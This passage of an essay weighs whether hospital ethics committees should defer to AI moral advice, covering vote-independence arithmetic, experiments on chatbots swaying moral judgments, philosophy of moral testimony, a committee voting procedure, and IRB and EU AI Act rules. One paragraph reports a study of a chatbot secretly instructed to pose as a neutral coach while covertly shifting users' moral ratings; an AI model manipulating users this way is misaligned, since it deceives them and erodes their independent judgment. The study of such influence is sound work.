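All seven members may have read the same one-page summary, taken the same one-day course and heard the same senior doctor speak first. If one source of error affected all of them, their votes would be worth only one vote. The probability that stopping is right would then be 73 percent if the AI is right 80 percent of the time, or 58 percent if the committee uses the more cautious 67.5 percent. These figures are upper limits, because members who shared every influence would all have voted the same way, and these members split 5 to 2. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the true figure lies between 54 and 73 percent.

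The AI can share the committee's mistakes too. It has probably learned from the textbooks the course was based on, and it may get the same summary. If the summary greatly overstates the patient's chance of waking, all seven members and the AI might recommend continuing. Their agreement would look like overwhelming support, even though they would all be relying on the same error.

Members' votes are least independent of the AI's verdict when they learn it before voting. Suppose two of the five members who would have voted to continue switch because the AI recommends stopping, making the vote 4 to 3 for stopping. Someone who treated those votes as independent would calculate odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or an 86 percent chance that stopping is better. But the evidence hasn't changed and still supports only a 54 percent chance. The calculation counts the AI's opinion three times, once directly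 and twice through the members who copied it.

### Evidence that AI advice changes moral judgments

An AI system can give different verdicts on the same ethical question. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked a December 2022 version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers varied. They then showed people one of the answers and asked them to judge a trolley dilemma. When the dilemma involved pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley, 63 percent approved of pushing after reading advice in favor of the sacrifice, compared with 25 percent after reading advice against it. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

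Eighty percent of the participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. They can't all have been right, because the judgments they said they would have made also differed according to which advice they had read. They estimated that only 67 percent of the other participants would have judged the same way without advice. The analysis covered the 767 of 1,851 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, so the effect may be smaller on less attentive readers, though committee members presumably do pay attention.

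The chatbot's arguments don't seem to explain its influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, an earlier version of *Justification optional*, repeated the bridge dilemma with and without the arguments. With arguments, 70 percent of participants approved of pushing after ChatGPT advised it, and 27 percent after it advised against it. Without them, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that offers a way out.

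In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, a person must decide whether to honor a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. In their first experiment, people rated an AI adviser as less reliable than a human philosopher, but both influenced their judgments equally.

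In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI for help with other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the AI to give useless advice. One participant whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project was told to try daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plants. Participants rated this AI much worse than the good one. Yet when it later gave sensible-looking advice about a moral conflict, it influenced them about as much as the good AI did. Under preemption, people should follow an adviser because of its track record, but these participants didn't take the track record into account. They had only a few exchanges to judge by, however, and a committee might pay more attention to a year of bad advice.

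The third experiment compared advice that came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. In both cases, the average answer moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale towards selling to the higher bidder, but it stayed on the side of keeping the promise, so most of these participants probably still preferred that. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. An ethics committee that did the same would catch ridiculous analyses but miss plausible mistakes.

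*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants. People who were more afraid of making mistakes followed both AI and expert advice more readily, but trust in AI made no difference. A new committee member who is afraid of making mistakes may therefore follow a chatbot's advice even while claiming to distrust chatbots.

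A chatbot can also be instructed to influence people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes one whose instructions presented it as a neutral ethics coach but told it to raise people's ratings of immoral acts if they were low and lower them if they were high, without revealing the direction. The study reports that such changes lasted. A hospital's AI should have no such instructions, but the committee can't assume this without asking to see the instructions it was given.

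### Reasons, verdicts and moral arbiters

People can agree with an adviser's verdict but not its reasons, or the reverse. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire, then showed each person three AI advisers. One recommended the option that the person's values favored and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on a competing value. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option.

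Participants were asked which adviser they would consult. In 40 percent of choices, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended against the option they favored. They picked the one that matched both their values and their favored option 31 percent of the time, and the one that matched only their favored option 29 percent of the time. They may have wanted to hear the best case against their own inclination. But the researchers inferred each person's favored option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The study also did not measure whether the advice changed people's minds.

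Participants became less willing to use an AI as its role grew. They rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult on a new task, but in 38 percent of choices about which one could act for them. This reluctance is little reassurance for hospitals, because a committee can refuse to give an AI a binding vote and still follow its advice nearly every time.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. In some, users repeatedly asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and accepted Claude's verdicts on their partners, relatives or opponents. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, in which the user systematically handed over moral judgment. Users rarely pushed back, partly because of how the researchers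 selected the conversations, since people who argue with an AI's moral verdicts are less likely to count as handing over their judgment.

The researchers found no case where a user had clearly ended up with a moral judgment that wasn't authentically their own. Their method could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it would have missed most such cases. Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this more positively than average. A hospital that evaluates its AI by asking whether members like it could therefore reward the system for taking over their judgment.

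All this evidence comes from individuals, mostly answering questions for which they had no professional responsibility. A committee may resist the AI's influence better, because one sceptical member can challenge the others. It may also do worse if everyone sees the verdict at once and each member takes the others' silence for agreement. The studies don't show which effect is stronger, so a procedure shouldn't rely on members to resist.

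### A working order for the committee

The committee can keep the AI's influence visible by controlling when members see its output:

1. The secretary gives members and the AI the same facts, including what nurses and relatives have reported, as far as privacy rules allow.
2. Before any discussion, each member privately writes down "stop" or "continue", how sure they are and their main reason.
3. Members read the AI's list of considerations without its verdict, check the claims that matter, discuss the case and vote.
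4. The secretary reveals the AI's verdict, together with the results of any test of whether wording or order changed it.
5. Members vote again, and each writes down why they did or didn't change their mind.

The private first votes are the only ones that neither the AI nor a persuasive colleague has influenced, so they come closest to the independent votes in the calculation. They still aren't fully independent, because everyone has read the same facts. Members should keep their first votes private until everyone has written one, since people may find it harder to abandon a view they have announced.

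Showing the considerations first lets members judge each one before they know which side it is meant to support. But members can guess the verdict from a list with nine points for stopping and three for continuing. The secretary can instead ask the AI for the strongest case for each option. If the preference that Park and colleagues found also holds for committees, the five members may be most willing to hear a case for stopping that starts from their own values. For example, the AI might argue that respect for the patient's life includes respect for how the patient wanted to live it.

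Writing down a view first can lead members to give the AI's verdict too little weight. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people tend to give other people's advice only about 20 to 30 percent of the weight in their own judgments. If a member who is right 60 percent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the AI's option would have a 73 percent chance of being better, so that weight would be too low. But if members' votes stay separate from the AI's verdict, the committee can weigh the verdict once, openly, at the end, and members don't each have to weigh it correctly.

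The written explanations are less reliable than the record of votes. Most participants in the 2023 trolley study thought the advice hadn't changed their judgment. In the Kent experiments, people who read good reasons reported rethinking their answers more than people who read none, although the reasons made no measurable difference. A member who writes "the argument about the burden of treatment persuaded me" may be sincere but mistaken. Comparing the votes before and after the verdict shows how far the committee moved without relying on members' explanations.

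Suppose the first vote in the ventilator case is 5 to 2 for continuing. The AI notes in its list that nobody has asked the children how the patient talked about a relative's long illness. A nurse asks them, and both remember the patient saying "never let them do that to me". One of the five then changes sides, making the vote 4 to 3. That change is based on evidence about the patient, so the committee should count it, and the secretary should give the AI the same information before revealing the AI's verdict. Now suppose that nobody asks the children, and the same member changes sides only after seeing the verdict, writing "the AI seems sure". The vote is again 4 to 3, but the committee should treat it as 5 to 2 when deciding how much weight to give the AI's verdict.

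## Whether moral questions may be settled on another's word

The last premise of the argument for deference is that nothing outweighs reliability, but many philosophers suspect that something does when the question is moral. If a doctor tells you that a drug is safe, you can reasonably believe it without reading the trials. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and she believes it's wrong only because the friend says so. This seems odd to many people, even if the friend is right.

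People who believe in moral facts have the hardest time explaining why it seems odd to take another's word on a moral question. Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that if some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and taking their word should seem no stranger than taking a geographer's. Denying moral facts doesn't automatically solve the puzzle, though. Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) points out that Allan Gibbard, who thinks moral judgments express the acceptance of norms, still holds that another person's confidence in a norm can count in favor of accepting it.

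### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about streets. A user asks about steak and animal suffering and gets the right answer. Howell thinks there would be something wrong with people who simply deferred to the app, even if everyone knew it was reliable.

He claims that knowing the answer without deferring would have been better, much as a Phillips screwdriver would have been better when only a flathead was in the drawer. He doesn't claim that people should refuse to defer. Young children and sociopaths should often defer, and so should ordinary adults in an emergency.

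Fear of being misled can't fully explain why moral deference seems odd, because deferring to one's own past views can seem just as odd. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to call his wife Lanie should believe that this is her name. But if he has also lost his moral views and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be strange for him to readopt that view just because he once held it.

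Howell also separates kinds of deference by what a person takes on trust. Applied to the ventilator case, they look like this:

| Kind of deference | What the committee takes on trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | A fact | The AI puts the chance of waking at 2 percent, and members who think that too low a chance advise stopping |
| Derivative | How to apply values it already holds | Members tell the AI that the patient's wishes come first and comfort second, and the AI works out that this favors stopping |
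| Foundational | A value | Members adopt the view that a 2 percent chance can't justify two more weeks of treatment, because the AI says so |

The puzzle concerns pure moral deference, where people take the moral answer itself on trust and not just facts that bear on it. Empirical deference seems harmless to Howell, derivative deference somewhat troubling, and foundational deference the most troubling. A committee that receives only the word "stop" can't tell whether it would be trusting the AI's facts or its moral judgment. The AI may have used a different prognosis, or it may have given less weight to a small chance of recovery than any member would.

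Derivative deference also raises a problem for committees that individuals don't face. Howell's example is a believer who asks a priest how to apply values the two of them share. But a hospital committee decides about someone else's life, so an AI that applied the members' values perfectly could still give the wrong advice if the patient's values were different.

### Knowing that and understanding why

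Hills's explanation is that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. On her account, a person who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. In Howell's example of what can be missing, someone who learns from the app that it's wrong to hurt animals that can't reason may have no idea whether it's also wrong to hurt animals that have no concept of themselves. Hills concludes that adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony.

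That conclusion may be too strong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad. If Eleanor ignored her friend, she would know less and wouldn't understand the ethics of meat any better. Sliwa adds that a friend can pass on reasons as well as verdicts, for instance by saying that an act is wrong because it's cruel. Nobody thinks that learning from textbooks stops physics students from understanding physics.

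Hills's explanation may also apply too broadly. *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) argues that it would count against ordinary methods such as intuition and reductio ad absurdum, which establishes a claim by showing that its denial leads to absurdity. People who see at once that an act is wrong often can't explain why, and we don't usually think less of them for it.

Howell makes a similar point with invented characters. Ursula reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, but she's bad at explaining herself and can't follow sophisticated explanations. She lacks understanding in Hills's sense, but most of us would still admire her. Sam has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. He asks Google Morals which theory is true and then explains its answer flawlessly, yet something seems to be missing.

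### Deference and character

Howell thinks Sam's belief lacks a connection to the rest of his character. A generous person believes in giving, wants to give and feels good about it. An app can supply the belief, but not the desire or the feeling. Howell compares this to accepting an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera while feeling nothing when it plays. The isolated belief may also conflict with the person's other views without their noticing, so that their praise and blame look random to others.

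Having to ask a moral question can reveal a fault. Someone who has to ask whether suffering is bad probably doesn't care enough about it, whereas not knowing the way from New York to Boston is mere ignorance. Sliwa agrees that there is a fault but denies that deference is to blame. She imagines a man who sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask what he should do. Something is badly wrong with him, but since he really doesn't know, phoning is the best thing he can do. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* goes further and treats deference as an important part of moral education.

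Howell can accept most of this, because he criticizes the person who defers rather than the act of deferring. But that limits how far his explanation counts against premise 5, since the child in the lake is better off with a rescuer who had to ask than with one who relied on his own judgment and walked away.

### Whether anyone can identify a moral expert

McGrath's explanation is that we rarely get clear evidence that anyone's moral judgment is unusually good. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but to check a moral adviser on disputed questions, we have to rely on our own moral judgment. Premise 3 has a similar problem.

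Sliwa replies that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either, so the difficulty of checking someone else's gives them no reason to prefer their own. We also trust other people's eyesight and arithmetic, although we can check them only by using eyesight and arithmetic. But people often disagree after rethinking a hard ethical case, whereas they nearly always agree after rechecking a sum, which weakens the comparison. And if neither the committee nor the AI can show that it's the better judge, the committee has no more reason to distrust its own vote than the AI's, and no reason to replace one with the other.

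McGrath's point can't explain all of the unease, since Howell stipulated that people know Google Morals to be reliable and deferring to it still seemed wrong to him. But it might explain much of the unease about real advisers. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that we are bothered by deferring to someone no better placed than we are. If so, the unease should fade when an adviser is clearly better placed, and a committee would again have to ask how good its evidence about the AI is.

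### In defense of moral advice

Sliwa thinks peculiar examples have misled philosophers, and she offers more ordinary ones. An engaged couple wonders whether it would be fair to ask the wealthier set of parents for more money towards the wedding. A journalist leaving for a dangerous region wonders whether dodging her family's questions would be lying. Each asks a friend whose judgment they trust and follows the advice, and nobody finds this disturbing.

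The couple have good reason to ask their friend. They would save money if asking for it were fair, so they have cause to distrust their own opinion. The friend may also be better at drawing the distinction, just as a doctor who has seen thousands of X-rays is better at telling a shadow from a tumor. Hills would call this advice and not testimony, because people who take advice still weigh it and decide for themselves. But as Sliwa points out, further reflection isn't always an improvement. By reflecting more, the couple might talk themselves into asking for the money.

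Concern about bias also gives a committee reason to listen to outsiders. Unlike the staff, the AI hasn't been worn down by the family's quarrel, though it may have biases of its own.

Sliwa argues that Eleanor's case seems odd because the ethics of eating meat is controversial. Another friend, equally thoughtful and generally as reliable, might have told Eleanor the opposite. Sliwa compares this to owning a painting that some distinguished experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner can't settle the matter by picking one expert and believing them, even though the question isn't a moral one.

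This weakens the argument for deference, because the ventilator case is much more like the disputed Monet than like the wedding. Seven people heard the case and split 5 to 2, and a different AI might well recommend continuing. So even a philosopher who sees nothing special about moral testimony would tell the committee not to settle this question on one adviser's word, unless it had evidence that the adviser was reliable on this kind of question. The committee has no such evidence for the moral part of the case.

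Max Lewis (2020) disputes Sliwa's diagnosis. He argues that explanations of this type, which trace the unease to something that also makes non-moral deference troubling, can't account for every troubling case, even when combined. If he is right, moral deference can be troubling for reasons other than the question being controversial.

*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) gives a more direct argument for deferring. Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimize their risk of acting wrongly. If following an expert lowers that risk, deferring may be permissible, admirable, and sometimes even required. He explains the remaining unease by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment. We want the members to care about this patient's suffering, but someone who defers may care only about doing whatever turns out to be right. Enoch also thinks we generally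 dislike opaque evidence in ethics, which indicates that an act is wrong without showing why. A one-word verdict from an AI is opaque in this sense.

### From a person to a committee

Enoch's argument is stronger when the decision affects someone other than the person making it. Someone working out how to live might reasonably accept a few mistakes in order to think for themselves. But a committee's mistakes affect a patient, who gains nothing from the members' moral growth. Suppose, using the invented figures from the earlier calculation, that the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the committee's majority vote in 71. A committee that ignored the AI to preserve its own understanding would give nine more patients in every hundred the worse recommendation.

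But on the same figures, a large enough majority should still overrule the AI. A duty to minimize risk therefore supports weighing the AI's verdict with the votes rather than letting it preempt them. The duty provides no guidance if nobody knows whether the AI or the committee is right more often.

Hills's argument also becomes stronger, because a committee has to explain its advice to the doctors, who may be free to reject it, and to the children, who will want to know why strangers recommended ending their parent's treatment. Reasons also help the doctors recognize when the advice is out of date. Suppose the committee advises stopping treatment because the chance of waking is 2 percent, and the neurologist later raises the estimate to 10 percent. If the doctors were told only to stop, they may not realize that the new estimate matters and that they need to consult the committee again.

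This doesn't require all seven members to understand everything. One member might grasp the legal issue and another the medical one, as long as someone can put the reasons together. A human vote doesn't guarantee a shared explanation either, because the five members who want to continue may have five different reasons, some of which the others would reject. A hospital that demands reasons from an AI should also demand them from its committee.

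Howell's explanation applies less well to a committee, which has no feelings of its own. Its members may want to follow the best available judge precisely because they care deeply about a patient. His worry about inconsistency is more relevant. If the members follow the AI about ventilators but their own views about feeding tubes, they may treat two very similar patients differently and be unable to explain why.

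Howell considers but rejects the explanation that may fit committees best. On this explanation, people who defer on moral questions may not be doing their job as moral agents, just as a surgeon who brings a textbook to an operation seems not to be doing a surgeon's job. Howell objects that nobody signed up for the job of moral agent. A man who distrusts his own judgment could say that he never agreed to be a deep moral thinker, and that the responsible course is to ask someone with better judgment.

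Members of a hospital ethics committee have agreed to deliberate about patients. If they simply pass on an AI's answer, they aren't doing what the hospital appointed them to do, however good the answer is. They could resign, or the hospital could openly give them a different job, such as checking the AI's facts. Whether the hospital may change their job depends partly on what it owes the people affected.

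### A bare verdict and a persuasive argument

Suppose the AI returns only the word "stop". The five members have confirmed the prognosis and still see no good reason to stop, but they change their advice because the AI is supposed to be better at ethical judgment. This is deference in the full sense, whether or not they believe the verdict. Howell distinguishes believing something on another's word from merely acting on it, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about how it looks. The committee could likewise issue advice that most of its members don't believe.

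If it were true, the committee could write to the children that the AI recommends stopping and has a better record than the committee does. This would be a reason of sorts, like the one a doctor gives when relying on a blood test without knowing the chemistry behind it. But laboratories have checked blood tests against known diagnoses, and nobody can check a moral verdict that way. The son would also have no reasoning to dispute, and he couldn't find out whether the AI had discounted his memories of the patient or never considered them.

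Now imagine that the AI gives an argument. It points out that the five members are treating continued ventilation as the cautious choice, although it would put the patient through two more weeks of suctioning and needles for a very small chance of waking. The members ask a nurse what those two weeks would involve and call the neurologist about the odds. Three of the five come to agree, making the vote 5 to 2 for stopping.

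By Howell's definition, these three haven't deferred, because deference depends on what sustains a belief, not on what prompted it. The difference would show if the vendor announced the next day that a fault had made the AI choose its verdicts at random. Members persuaded by the argument would still advise stopping, while those who had deferred would lose their reason to. Hills's objection doesn't apply to the persuaded members, since they can explain their view to the son in their own words. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can itself give moral understanding when it's cooperative and not mainly deferential.

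A member can follow an AI's argument and still defer to the AI on part of it. She might see for herself that the treatment is a burden and that the chance is small, but accept only on the AI's word that the burden outweighs the chance. She would then understand both considerations but defer on how they compare, the question that decides the case.

Members may also misjudge which of these they have done, because in experiments by Krügel and colleagues, a chatbot's advice influenced people about as much without arguments as with them. Being able to answer the son's strongest objection without going back to the AI would be better evidence that a member was persuaded.

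People can also be persuaded of something false. If the secretary had asked the same model for the best case for continuing, the three might never have changed their minds. An argument that members accept answers the objection to settling moral questions on another's word, but their acceptance doesn't make the conclusion more likely to be right than the strength of the argument warrants.

### Machines that inspire and machines that instruct

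Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that designers should build AI moral advisers that inspire users instead of instructing them. An "authority machine" tells users what to do and is meant to be taken at its word, like a friend who tells you it's raining. An "inspiration machine" gives users something to think about and leaves the conclusion to them, like a friend who points at the window.

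Inspiration has the practical advantage that its source needn't be reliable. In one example, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over a draft, and she finds a real mistake. An AI's questions could help a committee in the same way. But members have to think the questions are worth their time, and the biologist would be more likely to recheck her work if the remark came from a trained statistician.

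They favor a Socratic adviser, similar to the SocrAI proposal, that would question users about their reasons. They are less keen on systems that apply values the user has entered in advance. Users of such a system may feel that their moral work ended when they set it up, and may never question the values they started with.

The main difficulty in applying this to hospitals is that the three philosophers want AI advisers to make their users better people, and they say that consequences matter less than motives from that standpoint. A hospital has an ethics committee for the sake of its patients, and improving the members' motives doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong treatment. If an authority machine gave better advice, patients would have reason to prefer it.

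An adviser can also recommend a course of action by asking a question, such as "Why would you put the patient through this?" Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recognize that a machine can assert a moral claim through a pointed question, and that much depends on how users treat its output. Six members with a day's training may treat a Socratic adviser's questions as hints about the right answer.

### Losing the skill of deliberation

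Their other concern is moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of use. If members stop working through cases, they may get worse at noticing what matters in them. They would then be unprepared when the system was unavailable and less likely to catch its mistakes. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai follow the philosopher Shannon Vallor in thinking that moral skill also has value in itself, unlike skill at reading maps.

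Iskra Fileva argues that people have a duty to use their own moral judgment because a community is more likely to find moral truth if all its members contribute. Someone who always defers relies on others' effort without adding to it. If hundreds of hospital committees followed the same AI, they might all repeat the same mistake, with no committee reaching a different answer that could prompt the others to reconsider.

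Landes, Voinea and Uszkai offer indirect evidence for deskilling. They cite research showing that habitual GPS use harms spatial memory, which makes a similar effect in ethics plausible but doesn't demonstrate one. They also mention a study in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI systems play. Sliwa likewise thinks taking advice can build skill, as when a trainee learns to read X-rays by asking a supervisor about the difficult ones. But Go players find out who won, and trainees may learn what a biopsy showed, whereas committee members who copied an AI's way of weighing considerations would rarely find out whether they had improved.

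The median US ethics service handles three cases a year, so most committees may have little skill to lose, but handing even one of those cases to the AI would remove a third of the year's practice. Some loss might still be worth accepting if the AI were clearly better, just as most people accept that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic. But a committee would need to catch the AI's mistakes, which calculator users rarely have to do.

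Voting privately before seeing the AI's verdict helps here too, because members practice making judgments and can still learn from comparing theirs with the AI's. A hospital could also have members discuss a few closed cases each year without the AI, and check whether they begin to miss considerations they used to notice.

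## Who may decide, and who answers for the decision

The most reliable judge may still have no right to decide. If a wise neighbor slipped into the hospital and switched off the patient's ventilator, the neighbor's good judgment would not excuse it. If an AI likewise lacks the standing to decide, Premise 5 fails, however good the AI's record.

"Humans must decide" can mean that the law gives the decision to people, that somebody must be answerable for it, or that the people affected have a right to reasons from a person who bears responsibility. Each of these can be true without the others. A board member can cast a lawful vote and never explain it. A hospital is answerable for its heart monitors even though no person produced their readings. A nurse can fully explain a decision to a patient's son without having had the power to change it.

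### Votes on a US research board

The US rules for IRBs come close to excluding an AI member without mentioning AI. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each board to list its members by name, with their degrees, their experience and any job or shareholding that ties them to the institution. Except in expedited reviews, a study needs the approval of a majority of the members present at a meeting. A board may invite outside specialists to help with a difficult study, but they may not vote, and an AI could at most have a similar role. These rules may change, since Gill (2026) reports in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that the US health department plans to revise them.

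Hosseini and colleagues found no evidence that any board has given an AI a vote. They still want the regulations to state outright that an AI can't vote or count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting.

A binding AI verdict therefore seems unlawful for research that these rules cover. The rules also keep the AI from voting, but they barely limit how far members can defer to it, because they don't govern how members make up their minds. If every member votes for whatever the AI recommends, a majority has still approved the study.

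A board must give reasons only when it rejects a study. The researcher must receive them in writing and have a chance to respond. "The AI recommended rejection" would hardly be enough, because it gives the researcher nothing to respond to. A board that approves a study must report its decision but need not explain it. Participants, who would suffer from a wrong approval, learn about the study from its consent form but aren't told why the board allowed it.

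These rules don't apply to the ventilator committee, which only gives advice. The treatment decision probably belongs jointly to the doctors and whoever may legally speak for the patient. Since the committee has no authority to make that decision, it couldn't hand it to an AI.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers ethics committees

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out Europe's general rule on human oversight of AI. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

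It probably won't cover most AI advice to ethics committees even then. One way a system can count as high-risk is if its intended purpose is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list includes grading students, scoring borrowers and helping judges apply the law, but not advising hospital ethics committees or reviewing research. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive.

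Two entries on the list come close to covering this case. The first covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, or to revoke those services. The committee is asking whether treatment still does the patient any good, which is a different question from whether the patient is entitled to it. The son might still argue that a public hospital revokes a service when it stops ventilation on an AI's advice. The second entry covers emergency triage. An AI that ranked several emergency patients for the last available ventilator would come much closer to fitting that entry than one that advises on a single patient.

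A system can also be high-risk because EU product law covers it and requires an outside body to check it before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes the Medical Devices Regulation among those laws. That regulation might cover an ethics adviser sold as a guide to treatment, depending on its exact purpose.

The European Commission's view of human involvement is useful even for systems the law doesn't cover. A developer can't avoid high-risk status for a listed use just by adding a person who signs off. In one of the Commission's examples, an official asks a chatbot legal questions about someone's case, then decides whether that person gets care benefits. The chatbot is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the official remains responsible. A system that only summarizes medical reports is exempt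 if the official also reviews the relevant information.

By that standard, an AI that tells a committee to stop has the kind of influence that concerns regulators, even if the committee counts its answer as one opinion. An AI that summarizes the patient's chart doesn't have that influence, and one that lists considerations falls in between, because choosing which facts matter morally is already part of the judgment.

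### Answering for a decision to rely on AI

Germany's medical ethics committees, which review research, discussed AI at their working group's annual meeting in Berlin on 12 November 2026. Participants agreed that AI can support both review and administration, but that people must remain responsible for decisions, Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported. Their agreement is not a formal guideline. The group's chair, Georg Schmidt, expects AI to change the committees' work substantially in the coming years.

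The agreement leaves open what counts as "support" for review, which could mean anything from checking forms to drafting the decision. A committee that signed every draft without reading it would still be formally responsible.

The death of Ellen Roche in a trial at Johns Hopkins University, which Hosseini and colleagues describe, shows why responsibility matters. Federal investigators concluded that an inadequate review of the literature on the drug's risks had contributed to her death, and they put part of the blame on the researcher and part on the IRB. Human review didn't save Roche, but particular people had to account for what they had missed.

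Answerability would not necessarily be lost if an AI had done the review. Somebody would have chosen the AI, and investigators could ask what tests it had passed, whether its known weaknesses included literature searches, and who had the power to overrule it. A pharmacist answers for a dose that a machine measured, and a committee can likewise answer for relying on a tested adviser, even when the verdict came from an AI.

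This reply, however, applies only where the AI has been tested. A committee can defend relying on an AI to find missing consent items because it can measure how many the AI misses. It can't yet give that defense for a verdict on whether a 2 percent chance of waking justifies two more weeks of treatment. So the demand for an answerable person leads back to premise 3, because a committee without good grounds to trust the AI's moral verdict has no good answer when asked why it trusted it.

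Hosseini and colleagues go beyond answerability and hold that people must always make the final decision, because ethical oversight involves value judgments that nobody should outsource. As an argument against premise 5, this nearly assumes its conclusion. Their evidence about human supervision is more useful. They mention scientific papers with AI-generated errors, including a picture of an anatomically absurd rat, that got past authors, reviewers and editors before journals retracted them. Readers could catch those errors, but research boards don't publish their reviews, so outsiders may learn of a mistake only when it hurts someone.

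### The dignity argument

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka objects to handing high-stakes decisions to AI even if the AI always reaches the conclusions that human experts would. Her argument rests on recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. When a judge sentences a defendant or a doctor decides about life-saving treatment, that respect requires someone who understands what the decision means for the person's life and endorses the decision as their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.

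In her view, an AI can't do that because it lacks a body like ours, self-awareness and human vulnerability. It also reasons from data about other people. "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me," she writes.

She thinks the people who hand over decisions lose something too, because applying a rule to a particular person keeps raising the question of whether the rule is right. A committee member who must explain to two children why the hospital stops treatment at a certain point has more reason to question the hospital's policy than one who forwards a recommendation.

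The point about data is the weakest part. The neurologist's 2 percent figure is also based on people like the patient, and nobody thinks the neurologist insults the patient by giving it. A language model can also take in what a nurse says about this particular family, though it may weigh that information badly.

The point about endorsement is stronger, but it rules out less than it seems to. Susienka objects to people who report an AI's conclusion without making it their own. Three members who change their minds because of an AI's argument, and then defend the new view to the son, have made it their own, unlike members who only pass on a verdict of "stop." Between these cases are members who say, "We can't fully explain this verdict, but we chose to trust it, and we take responsibility for that." Susienka would probably find this inadequate, but it would be strange to demand more of a committee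 than of a doctor who endorses a treatment because of a trial whose statistics the doctor can't follow.

Patients also have a claim to the better decision. If an AI were known to give better advice, a committee that ignored it out of respect for an unconscious patient would be exposing that patient to the risk of a worse decision. Many people would rather get the right treatment from someone who relied on a machine than the wrong one from someone who agonized over the choice. Others might prefer the reverse, and a hospital could let people record their preference while they're well. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and that people whom human judges have treated unfairly might reasonably prefer it. But she argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

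Susienka doubts that a human signature could satisfy everyone. Supervisors are often reluctant to overrule a system, and she quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", people whose main role is to absorb blame for a system they only partly control. A committee that votes before seeing the AI's verdict is better placed than a supervisor who sees the verdict first, because its members can compare the verdict with their own votes.

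### Transparency and authority

*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, by Jeffrey Byrnes and Michael Robinson, starts from a case one of them handled as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had lived with HIV since birth began refusing his medication. He understood the risks, and his nurses were distressed by his refusal and by the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist explained that staff may sometimes override a refusal when a single dose would save a life, but this patient needed the drugs twice a day indefinitely, which was unworkable without his cooperation. The nurses could then explain to the family why his case was different.

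Suppose a program had only recommended that they respect his refusal. They could infer that autonomy had outweighed health, but not why. Seeing the program's numerical weights wouldn't help much either. Byrnes and Robinson compare that kind of explanation to saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

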